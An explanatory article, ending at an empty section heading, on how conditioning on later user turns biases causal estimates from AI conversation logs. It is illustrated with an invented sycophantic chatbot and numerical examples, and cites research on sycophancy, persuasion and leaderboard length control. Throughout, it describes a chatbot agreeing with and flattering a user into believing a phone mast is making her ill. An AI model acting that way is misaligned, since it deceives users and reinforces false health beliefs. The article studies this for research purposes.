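# Post-treatment conditioning errors in the analysis of multi-turn AI conversation logs

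## What causes what in a conversation log

Post-treatment conditioning is the error of estimating a cause's effect while holding constant, or selecting cases by, something the cause may already have changed. Statisticians had described the problem by 1984, but Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found it in 35 of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals, published from 2012 to 2014. The error is easy to make with logs of conversations between people and AI models, because everything a user writes after the model's first reply is partly a result of that reply.

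In an invented conversation, a woman tells a chatbot that she has been sleeping badly and wonders if the new phone mast near her house is to blame. The chatbot replies that she could well be right. She writes back that the mast is making her ill. The chatbot agrees again, more warmly, and by the end she is more convinced than she was at the start.

The chatbot may have agreed the second time because it agrees with everybody, or because the user worded her second message more firmly. If the firmer wording led to the agreement, it matters why she used it. The first reply may have encouraged her, or she may be someone who becomes more insistent whatever reply she gets. All of these explanations fit the same four messages in the log.

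If the chatbot endorsed her view because she had expressed it, this is sycophantic mirroring. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) likewise defines sycophancy as excessive mirroring, and divides it into agreement sycophancy (overly agreeable or flattering replies) and perspective sycophancy (taking on the user's viewpoint). To call the chatbot's endorsement mirroring is to claim that her expressing the view caused it. If the model would have blamed the mast for anyone's insomnia, even when the user hadn't suggested it, then its answer is a factual error rather than mirroring.

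### Terms, notation and the diagram

The treatment, T, is the thing whose effect the analyst wants to know. Here it could be the stance of the first reply or the model version that produced it. The outcome, Y, is what the treatment may change, such as the stance of the second reply or the woman's belief about the mast. A pre-treatment variable, such as her age, is fixed before the treatment occurs, so the treatment cannot have changed it. A post-treatment variable arises afterwards, and the treatment may have changed it. Every later user turn (any message a user writes after the model's first reply) is post-treatment, including the woman's second message.

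M is the code assigned to a later user turn, such as "firm" or "tentative". U stands for unrecorded facts about the user, such as how anxious she is, how easily she is persuaded, or what her neighbour told her last week. A_t is the model's reply number t, and H_t is the history, meaning everything said before that reply. H_1 is her opening message, and H_2 adds the first reply and her second message. Most of this notation follows *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026), which numbers replies from zero because the chatbot speaks first in its basic case. The paper uses "policy" for the rule that turns a history into a distribution over possible replies. The policy includes the model, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and settings such as how much randomness goes into the wording.

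A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. Following the arrows must never lead back to the same variable. A conversation meets this condition when every message has its own point, even though each side reacts to the other, because a later message cannot affect an earlier one. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* that leaving out an arrow is also a claim, namely that one variable does not directly affect the other.

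In the mast conversation, there is an arrow from T to M, because the first reply affects what she writes next, and an arrow from M to Y. There is also a direct arrow from T to Y, since the first reply can change her belief, or the next reply, without changing her second message. U has an arrow into M and, for some outcomes, into Y. If T is the stance of the first reply, her opening message has arrows into T, M and Y, and U has an arrow into her opening message.

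The opening message is then a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, a confidently worded opening might lead the chatbot to agree and also come from someone who would have stayed convinced anyway. M is a mediator because it lies on a path by which T affects Y. The total effect of T includes every causal path from T to Y, while the direct effect excludes those that pass through a named mediator. M is also a collider, a variable with two or more causes, because T and U both affect it.

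Conditioning means comparing cases at equal values of some variable. Analysts do it by adding a control to a regression, matching, splitting the data into strata or filtering out cases. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* distinguishes confounders, which can bias an estimate if the analyst does not condition on them, from colliders, which can bias it if the analyst does. Bashir and colleagues illustrate the collider with gum disease, which either poor cleaning or a faulty immune response can cause. In a sample of only patients with the disease, clean teeth become a sign of an immune problem, even though the two may be unrelated in the general population.

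An experiment supports the arrow from T to M. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 1,893 people one of three image generators, without telling them which, and asked them to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people with the older DALL-E 2. But running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from users changing how they wrote after seeing what the better model could do. In the terms above, about half the effect was direct and half went through M. The task involved pictures, and the generators kept no memory between prompts, so the numbers do not carry over to a chat about phone masts. Still, the model changed what people typed within a session that typically lasted 22 minutes.

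### Seven effects a study might be after

An estimand is the causal quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Let Y(t) be the outcome a user would have under treatment t, whether or not she got that treatment. She has one potential outcome for each treatment, and at most one of them happens. One estimand is the average effect of t compared with t′, E[Y(t) − Y(t′)], where E means the average over users.

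"The effect of the chatbot" could mean several contrasts of this form. Fresh and Shin separate them by what would have to change. Applied to the mast chatbot, and taking her belief as the outcome, their main estimands come out like this:

| Estimand | Question about the chatbot | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Do users blame the mast more if they land in the "agreeable chatbot" group? | The group a user is in |
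| Opening message | If the chatbot speaks first, does it matter whether it opens by voicing suspicion of masts? | The chatbot's first message |
| Policy | What happens to beliefs if the company deploys this model, prompt and settings instead of those? | The rule behind every reply |
| Message given history | After exactly this exchange, would a correction leave her less convinced than a second agreement? | A_t, with H_t the same |
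| Feature | Does agreement itself raise belief, apart from anything else about the text? | One property of the text |
| Whole conversation | Would she believe it more after this conversation than after that one? | The full transcript |
| Cumulative exposure | Does belief climb with the number of agreeing replies? | The running total of a feature |

They add two more that summarise message effects, one within groups of similar histories and one averaged across those groups.

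The assignment effect, which medical statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect, is the easiest to estimate and often the least interesting. When a test randomly gives users one of two model versions, it assigns them to a policy, so the assignment and policy effects are the same as long as the policy doesn't change. Fresh and Shin warn that it may change. A company may update the system during the test, or the system may learn from earlier users and apply what worked to later ones. Even a stable policy produces different replies to the same history on different runs, so its effect is an average over many conversations that may differ greatly.

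Feature effects are harder to estimate, and randomising messages does not isolate them. Suppose a researcher writes one agreeing reply and one disagreeing reply and assigns them by coin toss. The difference in belief is a sound estimate of the effect of those two texts. But the agreeing text is probably also shorter, warmer and less technical, and any of those features could have caused the difference. Counting agreeing replies over a whole conversation does not remove this confounding, which accumulates across replies. Estimating message effects requires separate assumptions about how conversation histories relate to outcomes.

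Fresh and Shin want researchers to choose the question first and then fit the design to it, for example by moving the randomisation closer to the message of interest, rather than settle for the assignment effect because it is easy to defend. Their advice seems right for conversation logs, where a regression that suits the question in one row of the table can give the wrong answer to the question in another.

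### Random assignment does not reach past the first reply

A company that tosses a coin to decide which model answers a user has randomised only T, not M, A_2 or anything later. Fresh and Shin illustrate this with a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll, both randomly assigned to a rude chatbot in a study of attitudes to democracy. The chatbot opens with the same words to each. The therapist calms things down, so that transcript contains little rudeness. The troll answers with an insult, and the exchange gets steadily worse. The two were in the same condition but had very different conversations, for reasons that probably also affect their attitudes to democracy.

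An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 users are randomly assigned the agreeable model, 50 of them trusting by temperament and 50 wary. After the first agreement, 40 of the trusting users and 10 of the wary ones come back with a firmer claim, and the model agrees a second time with only those 50. Suppose also that nothing the model writes affects belief, and that 60% of trusting users and 20% of wary ones end up blaming the mast. Among the 50 who got two agreements, 26 blame the mast (24 trusting, 2 wary). Among the other 50, 14 do (6 trusting, 8 wary). The gap between 52% and 28% comes entirely from the users' temperaments, though it looks like strong evidence that the second agreement persuades people. Comparing the randomised groups would correctly show no effect, since 40 out of 100 users would blame the mast under any model.

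Researchers encountered this problem before chatbots. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2020) examines conversations on a crisis text line, where the behaviour of volunteer counsellors and clients constantly shapes each other's. Its extreme example is "you're welcome", which counsellors write after clients thank them. The phrase would therefore turn up in conversations that had gone well, but this wouldn't mean that counsellors should write it more often. An agreeing A_2 may likewise be a response to the user's preceding turn.

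### When the user speaks first

Chatbot users usually write the first message, which counts as pre-treatment if the treatment could not have changed it. In the simplest case, a new user writes, the company's system then assigns a model at random, and the model replies. The treatment could not have affected the topic or wording of the opening message, so an analyst can safely condition on them.

When T is the stance of the first reply, the opening message still comes before T, but it is also one of T's causes, so the analyst has to condition on it as a confounder. Fresh and Shin note that when the user speaks first, the "opening message" row of the table merges into the "message given history" row, because the chatbot's first message is already a reply to the user.

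The opening message can determine which model answers. GitHub's *Auto mode in Copilot Chat available for all users* (2026) describes a setting that picks a model based on the complexity of the request and which models are available. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes a similar router in ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. It chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this", and was continually trained on signals that included users switching models. Under such a system, a raw comparison of two models partly compares easy questions with hard ones, so the analyst has to account for the opening message even though it is still pre-treatment.

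A conversation's first message is no longer pre-treatment if the user has already been talking to the assigned model. If the woman has had the agreeable model for a month, her twentieth conversation might open with a request for help with a letter to the council about the mast she says is ruining her health. That message is partly a product of her nineteen earlier conversations with the model under study. For a user with a long-running assignment, only what she wrote before her first session is clearly safe to condition on.

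Memory features also let earlier sessions influence the first reply. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has drawn on all of a user's past conversations unless the user turns this off, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources. It adds that shared links omit the record of which memories a reply drew on. A researcher using shared links may therefore have an H_1 of one sentence when the model had much more context.

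Jain and colleagues had 38 people use a study chatbot for two weeks, at an average of 90 queries each. They then put personal-advice questions to five models with and without each person's context, and had another model judge whether the advice found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile of the user raised agreement sycophancy by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. The sample is small and the models date from 2025, but the profile changed some models' first replies to the same questions. If the treatment T is the stance of that first reply, an unlogged memory profile is an unrecorded cause of T, and the same past chats may well have shaped what the user believes now.

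The user's choice of model complicates this further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT users can pick a model and a thinking level, within limits that depend on their plan. Users who pay for the strongest model and select it differ from users who take the default, so there is an arrow from U to T. A user who has already selected a model may also write the opening message to suit it, in which case the message comes after the treatment even though it appears first in the log.

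Zhang and colleagues faced an easier version of this problem on the crisis line. Counsellors chose their shifts, and conversations differed between shifts. Suicidal thoughts came up in 28% of conversations at the morning peak and 22% in the afternoon, while 75% of conversations reached a proper close between midnight and 6 AM, compared with 68% between noon and 6 PM. Within a shift, the platform matched counsellors and clients at random, so comparing counsellors only within shifts accounted for these differences. A log of people choosing their own chatbot seldom has an equivalent of the shift, because only the user knows the reasons for the choice.

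### Outcomes in the model and outcomes in the user

Y can be something the model does, such as agreeing in A_2, or a state of the user, such as a belief, a satisfaction rating or a decision to write to the council. U affects the model's behavior and the user's state through different paths.

A language model knows about a user only what the text in its input reveals. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers that the interface is stateless, so they normally send the full conversation with every request, and that the earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless unless the developer supplies the earlier messages. The woman's anxiety can therefore affect A_2 only through words in the model's input. If two users have identical inputs and the same policy, they face the same distribution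 of replies, however different they are as people. In the diagram for a model-behaviour outcome, U therefore has arrows into the user's messages but none into Y.

This holds for the complete input, but analysts rarely work with it. Coding M discards most of the wording. Two messages can both be coded "firm" when one is calm and the other frantic, and the model may well respond to the difference. Unlogged memory creates the same problem. In either case, some of U's influence on the reply doesn't pass through the variables in the dataset, so the graph needs the arrow from U to the reply restored.

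When the outcome is a state of the user, such as a belief, there is always an arrow from U to Y. A trusting person is more likely than a wary one to end up blaming the mast, even if both type the same words and read the same replies, and adjusting for more of the transcript will not remove that difference. A researcher could measure the belief before treatment by asking users about it, but the question may change how they react to what follows. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off formally in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*. Fresh and Shin designed their framework for outcomes measured after the conversation ends, and they leave outcomes that are features of the conversation itself to a future extension. Their warnings about U therefore apply fully to studies of belief, but apply to studies of model behaviour only to the extent that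 the recorded history is incomplete.

Conditioning on a collider causes bias when its other cause, here U, affects the outcome through a separate path. U has such a path to the user's belief but, given the whole input, not to the second reply. The path from T through M to Y exists for both outcomes, so holding M fixed blocks it in either case.

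## How controlling for later user turns removes part of the effect

If one chatbot version leads users to write more firmly than another, controlling for how firmly each user wrote removes part of the difference between versions that the analyst is trying to measure. This is called blocked mediation, or overcontrol in some textbooks. An analyst may want this control because people who write firmly tend to end up convinced regardless of what the chatbot replies.

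Two equations show how much goes missing. Suppose for now that the analyst has managed to record U, the user's own disposition. Leaving out constants and random noise:

M = δT + λU

Y = τT + βM + γU

Here δ is how much the treatment changes the user's later message, and β is how much that message changes the outcome. Everything the treatment does by other routes goes into τ, while λ and γ are the effects of the user's disposition on the message and the outcome. Substituting the equation for M into the equation for Y gives:

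Y = (τ + βδ)T + (γ + βλ)U

The total effect of the treatment is therefore τ + βδ, and a plain comparison of randomised groups estimates it. A regression that also includes M and U estimates only τ, because it compares users who wrote the same kind of message and so leaves out the treatment's effect on messages. A larger sample only makes the estimate of τ more precise.

### An example with 2,000 conversations

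Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 conversations to an ordinary chatbot (T = 0) and 1,000 to a sycophantic version (T = 1). In each group, half the users are strongly convinced from the start that a phone mast is making them ill (U = 1). The chance that a user restates the claim firmly after the first reply is 0.1 + 0.4T + 0.4U. The chance that the user believes it at the end is 0.1 + 0.1T + 0.2M + 0.5U, where M is 1 for a firm restatement and 0 otherwise. The expected numbers of believers are:

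| User at the start | Restates firmly? | Believers, ordinary version | Believers, sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less convinced | No | 45 of 450 (10%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |
| Less convinced | Yes | 15 of 50 (30%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| Strongly convinced | No | 150 of 250 (60%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Strongly convinced | Yes | 200 of 250 (80%) | 405 of 450 (90%) |
| Everyone | | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

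The sycophantic version produces 180 extra believers, a total effect of 18 percentage points. The gap is 10 points in each of the four rows above the total, so an analyst who holds both U and M fixed would report an effect of 10 points.

The other 8 points arise because the sycophantic chatbot leads more users to restate the claim firmly. With the ordinary chatbot 300 users do so, and with the sycophantic one 700 do. A firm restatement raises the chance of believing the claim by 20 points, so the 400 extra restatements produce 80 extra believers. The direct effect produces the other 100.

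Controlling for U alone removes none of the effect here, because initial conviction is a pre-treatment variable. Belief rises by 18 points in both groups, from 12% to 30% among the less convinced users and from 70% to 88% among the strongly convinced.

The error can be larger than this. If the sycophantic version worked only by encouraging users to restate the claim, τ would be zero and the controlled analysis would show no effect, despite 80 extra believers. Controlling for restatements can also exaggerate an effect. People often repeat themselves more firmly when someone contradicts them, so an agreeable chatbot might make firm restatements rarer. If the sycophantic version lowered the chance of a firm restatement by 40 points instead of raising it, the total effect would be 10 − 8 = 2 points, but the controlled estimate would still be 10 points.

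Until recently, Arena, a website that ranks AI models from people's votes and session records, had a version of this problem. Its steerability score for AI agents used to measure only whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). A correction is a later user turn, and a better model may need fewer of them. Imagine that one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 turns and another makes 30, users correct every mistake, and both models fix 80% of them. Both would score 80%, though the first leaves 2 mistakes unfixed and the second leaves 6. On 30 September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it can judge, so that getting something right the first time counts. Two weeks later it made a similar change to its score for command-line errors, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

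### Do replies change users, and do users change replies?

The product βδ is zero unless replies change what users write and what users write changes something afterwards. The image-generator experiment by Jahani and colleagues is good evidence that a model changes what its users type, although it didn't study conversations. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for influence in both directions during a debate.

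The researchers recruited 266 US adults and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view and could search the web. The other two groups debated for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposing side. In one of those groups, the model also had personal information about the participant, including demographic details and their written argument on the topic. The researchers measured how far each person's opinion moved on a five-point scale, in either direction, and asked the model to rate its own opinion after reading the conversation.

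People's opinions moved 0.12 points more in the standard chatbot group than in the control group, and 0.18 points more in the personalised group. Neither difference was statistically significant. The model's rating moved by 1.20 and 1.46 points, and both shifts were highly significant. The average distance between person and model fell from about 3.5 points to 1.7 in both groups, mostly because the model gave ground. (The paper puts its analysed sample at 259 people, but its three groups add up to 249.)

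This is weak evidence that replies change users' beliefs, but it isn't strong evidence against that either. The control group also read an opposing argument written by a language model, so the 0.12 is the difference between debating with an AI and reading an AI's argument. A study of 249 people could also easily miss a small effect.

δ is about what users write, which can change even if their final opinion does not. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label whether each person's stance shifted between one message and the next, with one model reply in between. Shifts were most common early on and became rarer later in the debate, so many people seem to have wavered and then returned to their original view. This part of the study had no comparison group, so some of the wavering might have happened without the replies. They also report that people's stance changed 83% of the time after the model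 asked them about sources. That figure comes only from the 73 people whose opinion had changed by the end, so it probably overstates how often such questions work.

The model's change is better evidence that user turns affect replies. But in the control group, the model wrote a single statement and had no conversation, so its change was zero by design. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of people's arguments from the effect of having any conversation.

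Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, did separate them. They gave eight models decision problems in a neutral framing and in one designed to trigger a bias, such as the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). A model's bias score was higher the more its answer depended on the framing, up to a maximum of 1. They tested each model with no earlier user turn, after a neutral user turn, and after a user turn that expressed a bias.

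Adding the neutral turn alone changed the average score of all eight models. The score rose in seven of them, by between 0.019 for GPT-4o and 0.086 for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 0.350 with no earlier turn. It fell by 0.101 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing the neutral turn with a biased one lowered the score in six models, though one of these drops was too small to distinguish from zero. For GPT-4o, the neutral turn added 0.019 and the bias subtracted 0.020, so researchers without the neutral condition would have concluded that the user's message made no difference.

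The experiment used 2024 models, user turns written by an AI, and only one exchange before the decision. The model also wrote a short acknowledgement after the user turn, so the measured effect of adding a user turn includes the effect of that reply. Even so, β is clearly not zero for these models, and it can have either sign.

Models also differ in how much they rely on information from the user's earlier turns rather than their own. Pan, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 52 models for this in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*. Among the open-weight models, instruction-tuned models strongly favoured the user's information, while reasoning models favoured it only weakly. In training experiments, tuning a model on human preferences increased this bias, and training it on written-out reasoning reduced it. Two versions of a chatbot may therefore respond differently to the same firm message, which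 matters when an analyst wants to hold that message fixed.

### When the direct effect is the right question

A company deciding whether to release the sycophantic version needs to know the 18-point figure. After release, the model's replies will influence what users write next, and an analysis that holds users' messages constant leaves out the effect of that influence.

The 10-point figure is relevant to other questions. A developer may want to know whether a new version gives in more easily than the old one to the same firm message. The outcome is then the next reply, and a valid comparison requires giving both versions an identical message. Or a company may plan to change the interface so that users rarely restate their claims, and want to know how much of the harm would remain.

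To define a direct effect exactly, let Y(t, m) be the outcome a user would have under treatment t if her later message were m. The controlled direct effect sets the message to the same value for everyone:

E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]

The natural direct effect instead gives each user the message she would have written to the ordinary chatbot, which is M(0):

E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]

In the example above, the controlled and natural direct effects are both 10 points, because the sycophantic version adds the same amount to belief whether or not the user restates the claim. Suppose instead that it adds nothing for users who don't restate the claim and 20 points for those who do. The controlled direct effect is then 0 or 20 points, depending on which user message the analyst holds fixed. The natural direct effect is 6 points, because 30% of users restate the claim to the ordinary chatbot. The total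 effect is 22 points. If an analyst reports "the direct effect" without specifying which one, it could mean 0, 6 or 20 points.

Randomising the version is enough to estimate the total effect. Estimating a direct effect also requires the analyst to measure every common cause of the user's later message and the outcome, because that message isn't randomised. In the example, the analyst would have to measure U. If U is missing from the data, controlling for M can create false differences as well as hide real ones, as the next section explains.

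The natural direct effect also requires that the treatment not affect any of those common causes, but in a long conversation it usually does. If M is the user's fifth message, the model's earlier replies probably influenced both that message and the user's final belief, and those replies depend on which version the user got.

The comparison also needs enough users of each kind. In the example, only 50 strongly convinced users got the sycophantic version and did not restate their claim. If the sycophantic version had a stronger effect on users' messages, there might be none, and the estimate for that row would depend entirely on the regression's assumptions.

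A researcher can avoid some of this by directly holding the user's message constant, for example by replaying old user turns to a new model. This approach has its own problems, which a later section covers.

### Comparing answers as if they had the same length

People who evaluate chatbots often want to estimate a direct effect. Human voters and AI judges tend to prefer longer answers, so a model can climb a ranking by writing more. Length is a feature of the reply rather than of a user turn, but it has the same place in the diagram as M because the model determines the length and the length affects the verdict.

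AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The result is a win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They explicitly treat length as an unwanted mediator and base their method on the controlled direct effect. In simplified notation, they fit

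P(win) = logistic(a + b·tanh(L/s) + c·d)

where a is the difference between the two models, L is the difference in length between their answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and d is the difficulty of the instruction. The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and tanh flattens out, so that an answer already much longer than its rival gains little from extra words. They then set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all the instructions.

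The adjustment reduced the reward for length. Without it, the win rate of the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, ranged from 22.9% when prompted to be concise to 64.3% when prompted to be verbose. With length control, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The score's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The adjusted score therefore predicts human votes better, but this doesn't confirm that it isolates the direct effect, because the voters may have rewarded length too.

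Dubois and colleagues also found a way to cheat their own method, which illustrates why common causes of M and Y matter. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. These mostly useless answers had a win rate of 3.7%. But all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. Limiting the size of the length coefficient lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

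The adjustment also did not remove all sensitivity to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the length it was told to aim for changed. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a model that has to write a shorter answer will probably leave things out.

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar adjustment in August 2024. Visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024; first published by LMSYS as *Does style matter?*) describes the adjustment, which adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings,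 bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect. With these controls, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

The post calls length a confounder and says that the adjusted scores better reflect a model's intrinsic ability. But length is a mediator here, and the adjusted scores estimate which model people would prefer if both wrote equally long, similarly formatted answers. Even that estimate is valid only if length and votes have no unmeasured common cause. Li and colleagues give an example of such a cause: when a model explains its reasoning step by step, its answer gets both longer and better. The regression may attribute part of the explanation's benefit to length, and so lower the score of a model that explains its reasoning.

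LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to tone by controlling for the number of emoji and for sentiment on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena acknowledges that positive answers may also be better in ways it has not measured. These controls would be a poor choice for studying sycophancy. Flattery is positive in tone, so holding tone constant removes much of its effect on votes.

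In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affects votes differently there. In May 2026, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had already been talking to, so it added a term for each preference. These adjustments are safer than the ones for style because the position of an answer and the earlier conversation are settled before either model writes its reply.

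### Explaining an effect by what the replies contained

Researchers also hold a mediator fixed to find out how an effect works. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 people in the UK. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. One told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to moral values, and another to supply facts and evidence. The facts prompt worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

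It also produced the most checkable claims. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the opinion change within each prompt, then compared the prompts. Comparing individual conversations would have been misleading, because someone who keeps asking for evidence gets more of it and may also be easier to persuade. Prompts were assigned at random, so people's openness to persuasion should be about the same across them. Across prompts, each extra claim went with a further 0.30 points of opinion change.

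They then used a machine-learning model to predict the average number of claims in each randomised condition, and predicted opinions from those averages. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions, and for 75% among models that had their developers' own post-training. The 44% would be the share of the effect that passes through claims only if the prompts and models changed opinions solely by changing the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence probably changes the tone and structure of the argument too.

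In a follow-up that manipulated the replies themselves, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI shifted opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. When they included the number of claims in a regression comparing AI with all their human persuaders, the remaining difference was about one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers correctly read this as a sign that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. Someone looking only at that regression might wrongly conclude that AI is no more persuasive than people.

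To test this, they randomly assigned some people to an AI restricted to human length and speed. It averaged 55 words a message with a 92-second wait, while the unrestricted AI averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. The restricted AI made 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. The unrestricted AI beat debaters who had trained against it by 4.1 points, while the restricted AI tied with them (difference 0.0, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

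The experiment is stronger evidence than the regression because the researchers set the limits themselves, so no trait of the user could have influenced them. But the limits affected more than just the number of claims. People rated the restricted AI's arguments about 12 points weaker, felt 7 points less understood, and enjoyed the conversation 6 points less. The experiment shows that speed and volume matter, and the number of claims is the most likely reason.

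The training allows a small check on this, because it led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation. At the 2025 rate of 0.30 points per claim, that should have made them about half a point more persuasive. The estimated gain was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, which is consistent with both that prediction and no gain.

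## How controlling for later user turns creates false differences

Few conversation logs record how convinced a user was before she started typing. In the example above, an analyst who held both that initial conviction and the firmness of the later message fixed got the direct effect, which was 10 of the total 18 points. An analyst who has only the messages and controls for firmness gets neither the direct effect nor the total. Random assignment had made the two groups of users equally convinced at the start, but controlling for firmness makes them unequal. Statisticians call the resulting error collider bias.

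The false difference arises because a firm message can have two causes. A woman may insist that the mast is making her ill because she was sure of it before she opened the app, or because the chatbot agreed with her and she grew more confident. The ordinary chatbot gives little encouragement, so most people who write firmly to it were already convinced. The sycophantic version also gets firm messages from people who began with a vague suspicion. Among people who send firm messages, then, users of the sycophantic version were less convinced to begin with. That alone makes them less likely to end up blaming the mast, which hides some of the harm the sycophantic version did.

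Among users who don't write firmly, those with the sycophantic chatbot are also less convinced on average. Someone who stays tentative even after the sycophantic chatbot agrees with her probably had little conviction to start with, while plenty of convinced users stay tentative with the ordinary one. The sycophantic version's users can be less convinced in both groups, even though the two versions have equally convinced users overall, because most of them are in the firm group, where conviction is higher under either version.

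### The same 2,000 conversations with less information

The next table regroups the 2,000 conversations by the later message alone. The analyst can see which users were believers at the end but not which were strongly convinced at the start.

| Later message | Convinced at start, ordinary version | Convinced at start, sycophantic version | Believers at end, ordinary version | Believers at end, sycophantic version |
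|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 250 of 300 (83.3%) | 450 of 700 (64.3%) | 215 of 300 (71.7%) | 505 of 700 (72.1%) |
| Not firm | 250 of 700 (35.7%) | 50 of 300 (16.7%) | 195 of 700 (27.9%) | 85 of 300 (28.3%) |
| Everyone | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 590 of 1,000 (59%) |

In each of the first two rows, the versions differ by about half a point in final belief. The analyst would conclude that the two versions are equally harmless, even though the sycophantic version produced 180 more believers.

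Being strongly convinced at the start raises the chance of believing the claim at the end by 50 points. Among firm messages, the difference in starting conviction therefore changes the comparison by

0.5 × (0.643 − 0.833) = −0.095

or about −9.5 points. The calculation for the other messages, 0.5 × (0.167 − 0.357), gives the same result. Adding −9.5 to the direct effect of 10 leaves half a point. The control has done two kinds of damage: it removed the 8 points that pass through firm messages, and then took away another 9.5 by making the groups unequal.

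Now suppose the direct effect is zero, so the sycophantic version does harm only by getting more people to restate the claim. Of its 1,000 users, 490 believe the claim, compared with 410 of 1,000 for the ordinary version, a true effect of +8 points. But among users who sent firm messages, 435 of 700 with the sycophantic version believe the claim (62.1%), compared with 215 of 300 with the ordinary one (71.7%). Among the other users, 55 of 300 believe it with the sycophantic version (18.3%), compared with 195 of 700 with the ordinary one (27.9%). Both gaps are about −9.5 points. An analyst who compared users within these groups would report that sycophancy protects people from a false belief, and with 2,000 conversations the result would be statistically significant.

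The estimate would also be −9.5 points if nothing either side wrote affected belief. Each version would then end with 350 believers, and the entire difference would come from controlling for later user turns.

### The size of the error

Montgomery and colleagues derive a general formula for this. In the notation used here, an analyst who compares users with the same later message M = m will on average get

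τ + γ[E(U | T = 1, M = m) − E(U | T = 0, M = m)]

where τ and γ are the direct effect and the effect of disposition, as before, and the bracket is the difference in average disposition between the two groups being compared. If M were a pre-treatment variable, random assignment would make the bracket zero. An analyst who controls for M, instead of picking one value of it, gets an average of the errors at each value. Montgomery and colleagues weight them by how common each value is, and point out that they will rarely cancel.

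They work through the case where M has no effect on the outcome, so τ is also the total effect. When M does affect the outcome, the error relative to the total effect also includes the lost βδ. In the mast example, this error is −8 − 9.5 = −17.5 points.

The bracket is negative in the example because users of the sycophantic version need less conviction to write a firm message. Its sign depends on how the treatment changes messages. If agreement instead makes firm restatements rarer, as in the earlier variant of the example, the rate might fall from 50% to 10% among less convinced users and from 90% to 50% among strongly convinced ones. Users who still write firmly to the sycophantic version are then especially likely to have been convinced from the start, and the error becomes +9.5 points. The analyst would report an effect of 19.5 points when the direct effect is 10 and the total effect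 is 2.

### What happened in two real experiments

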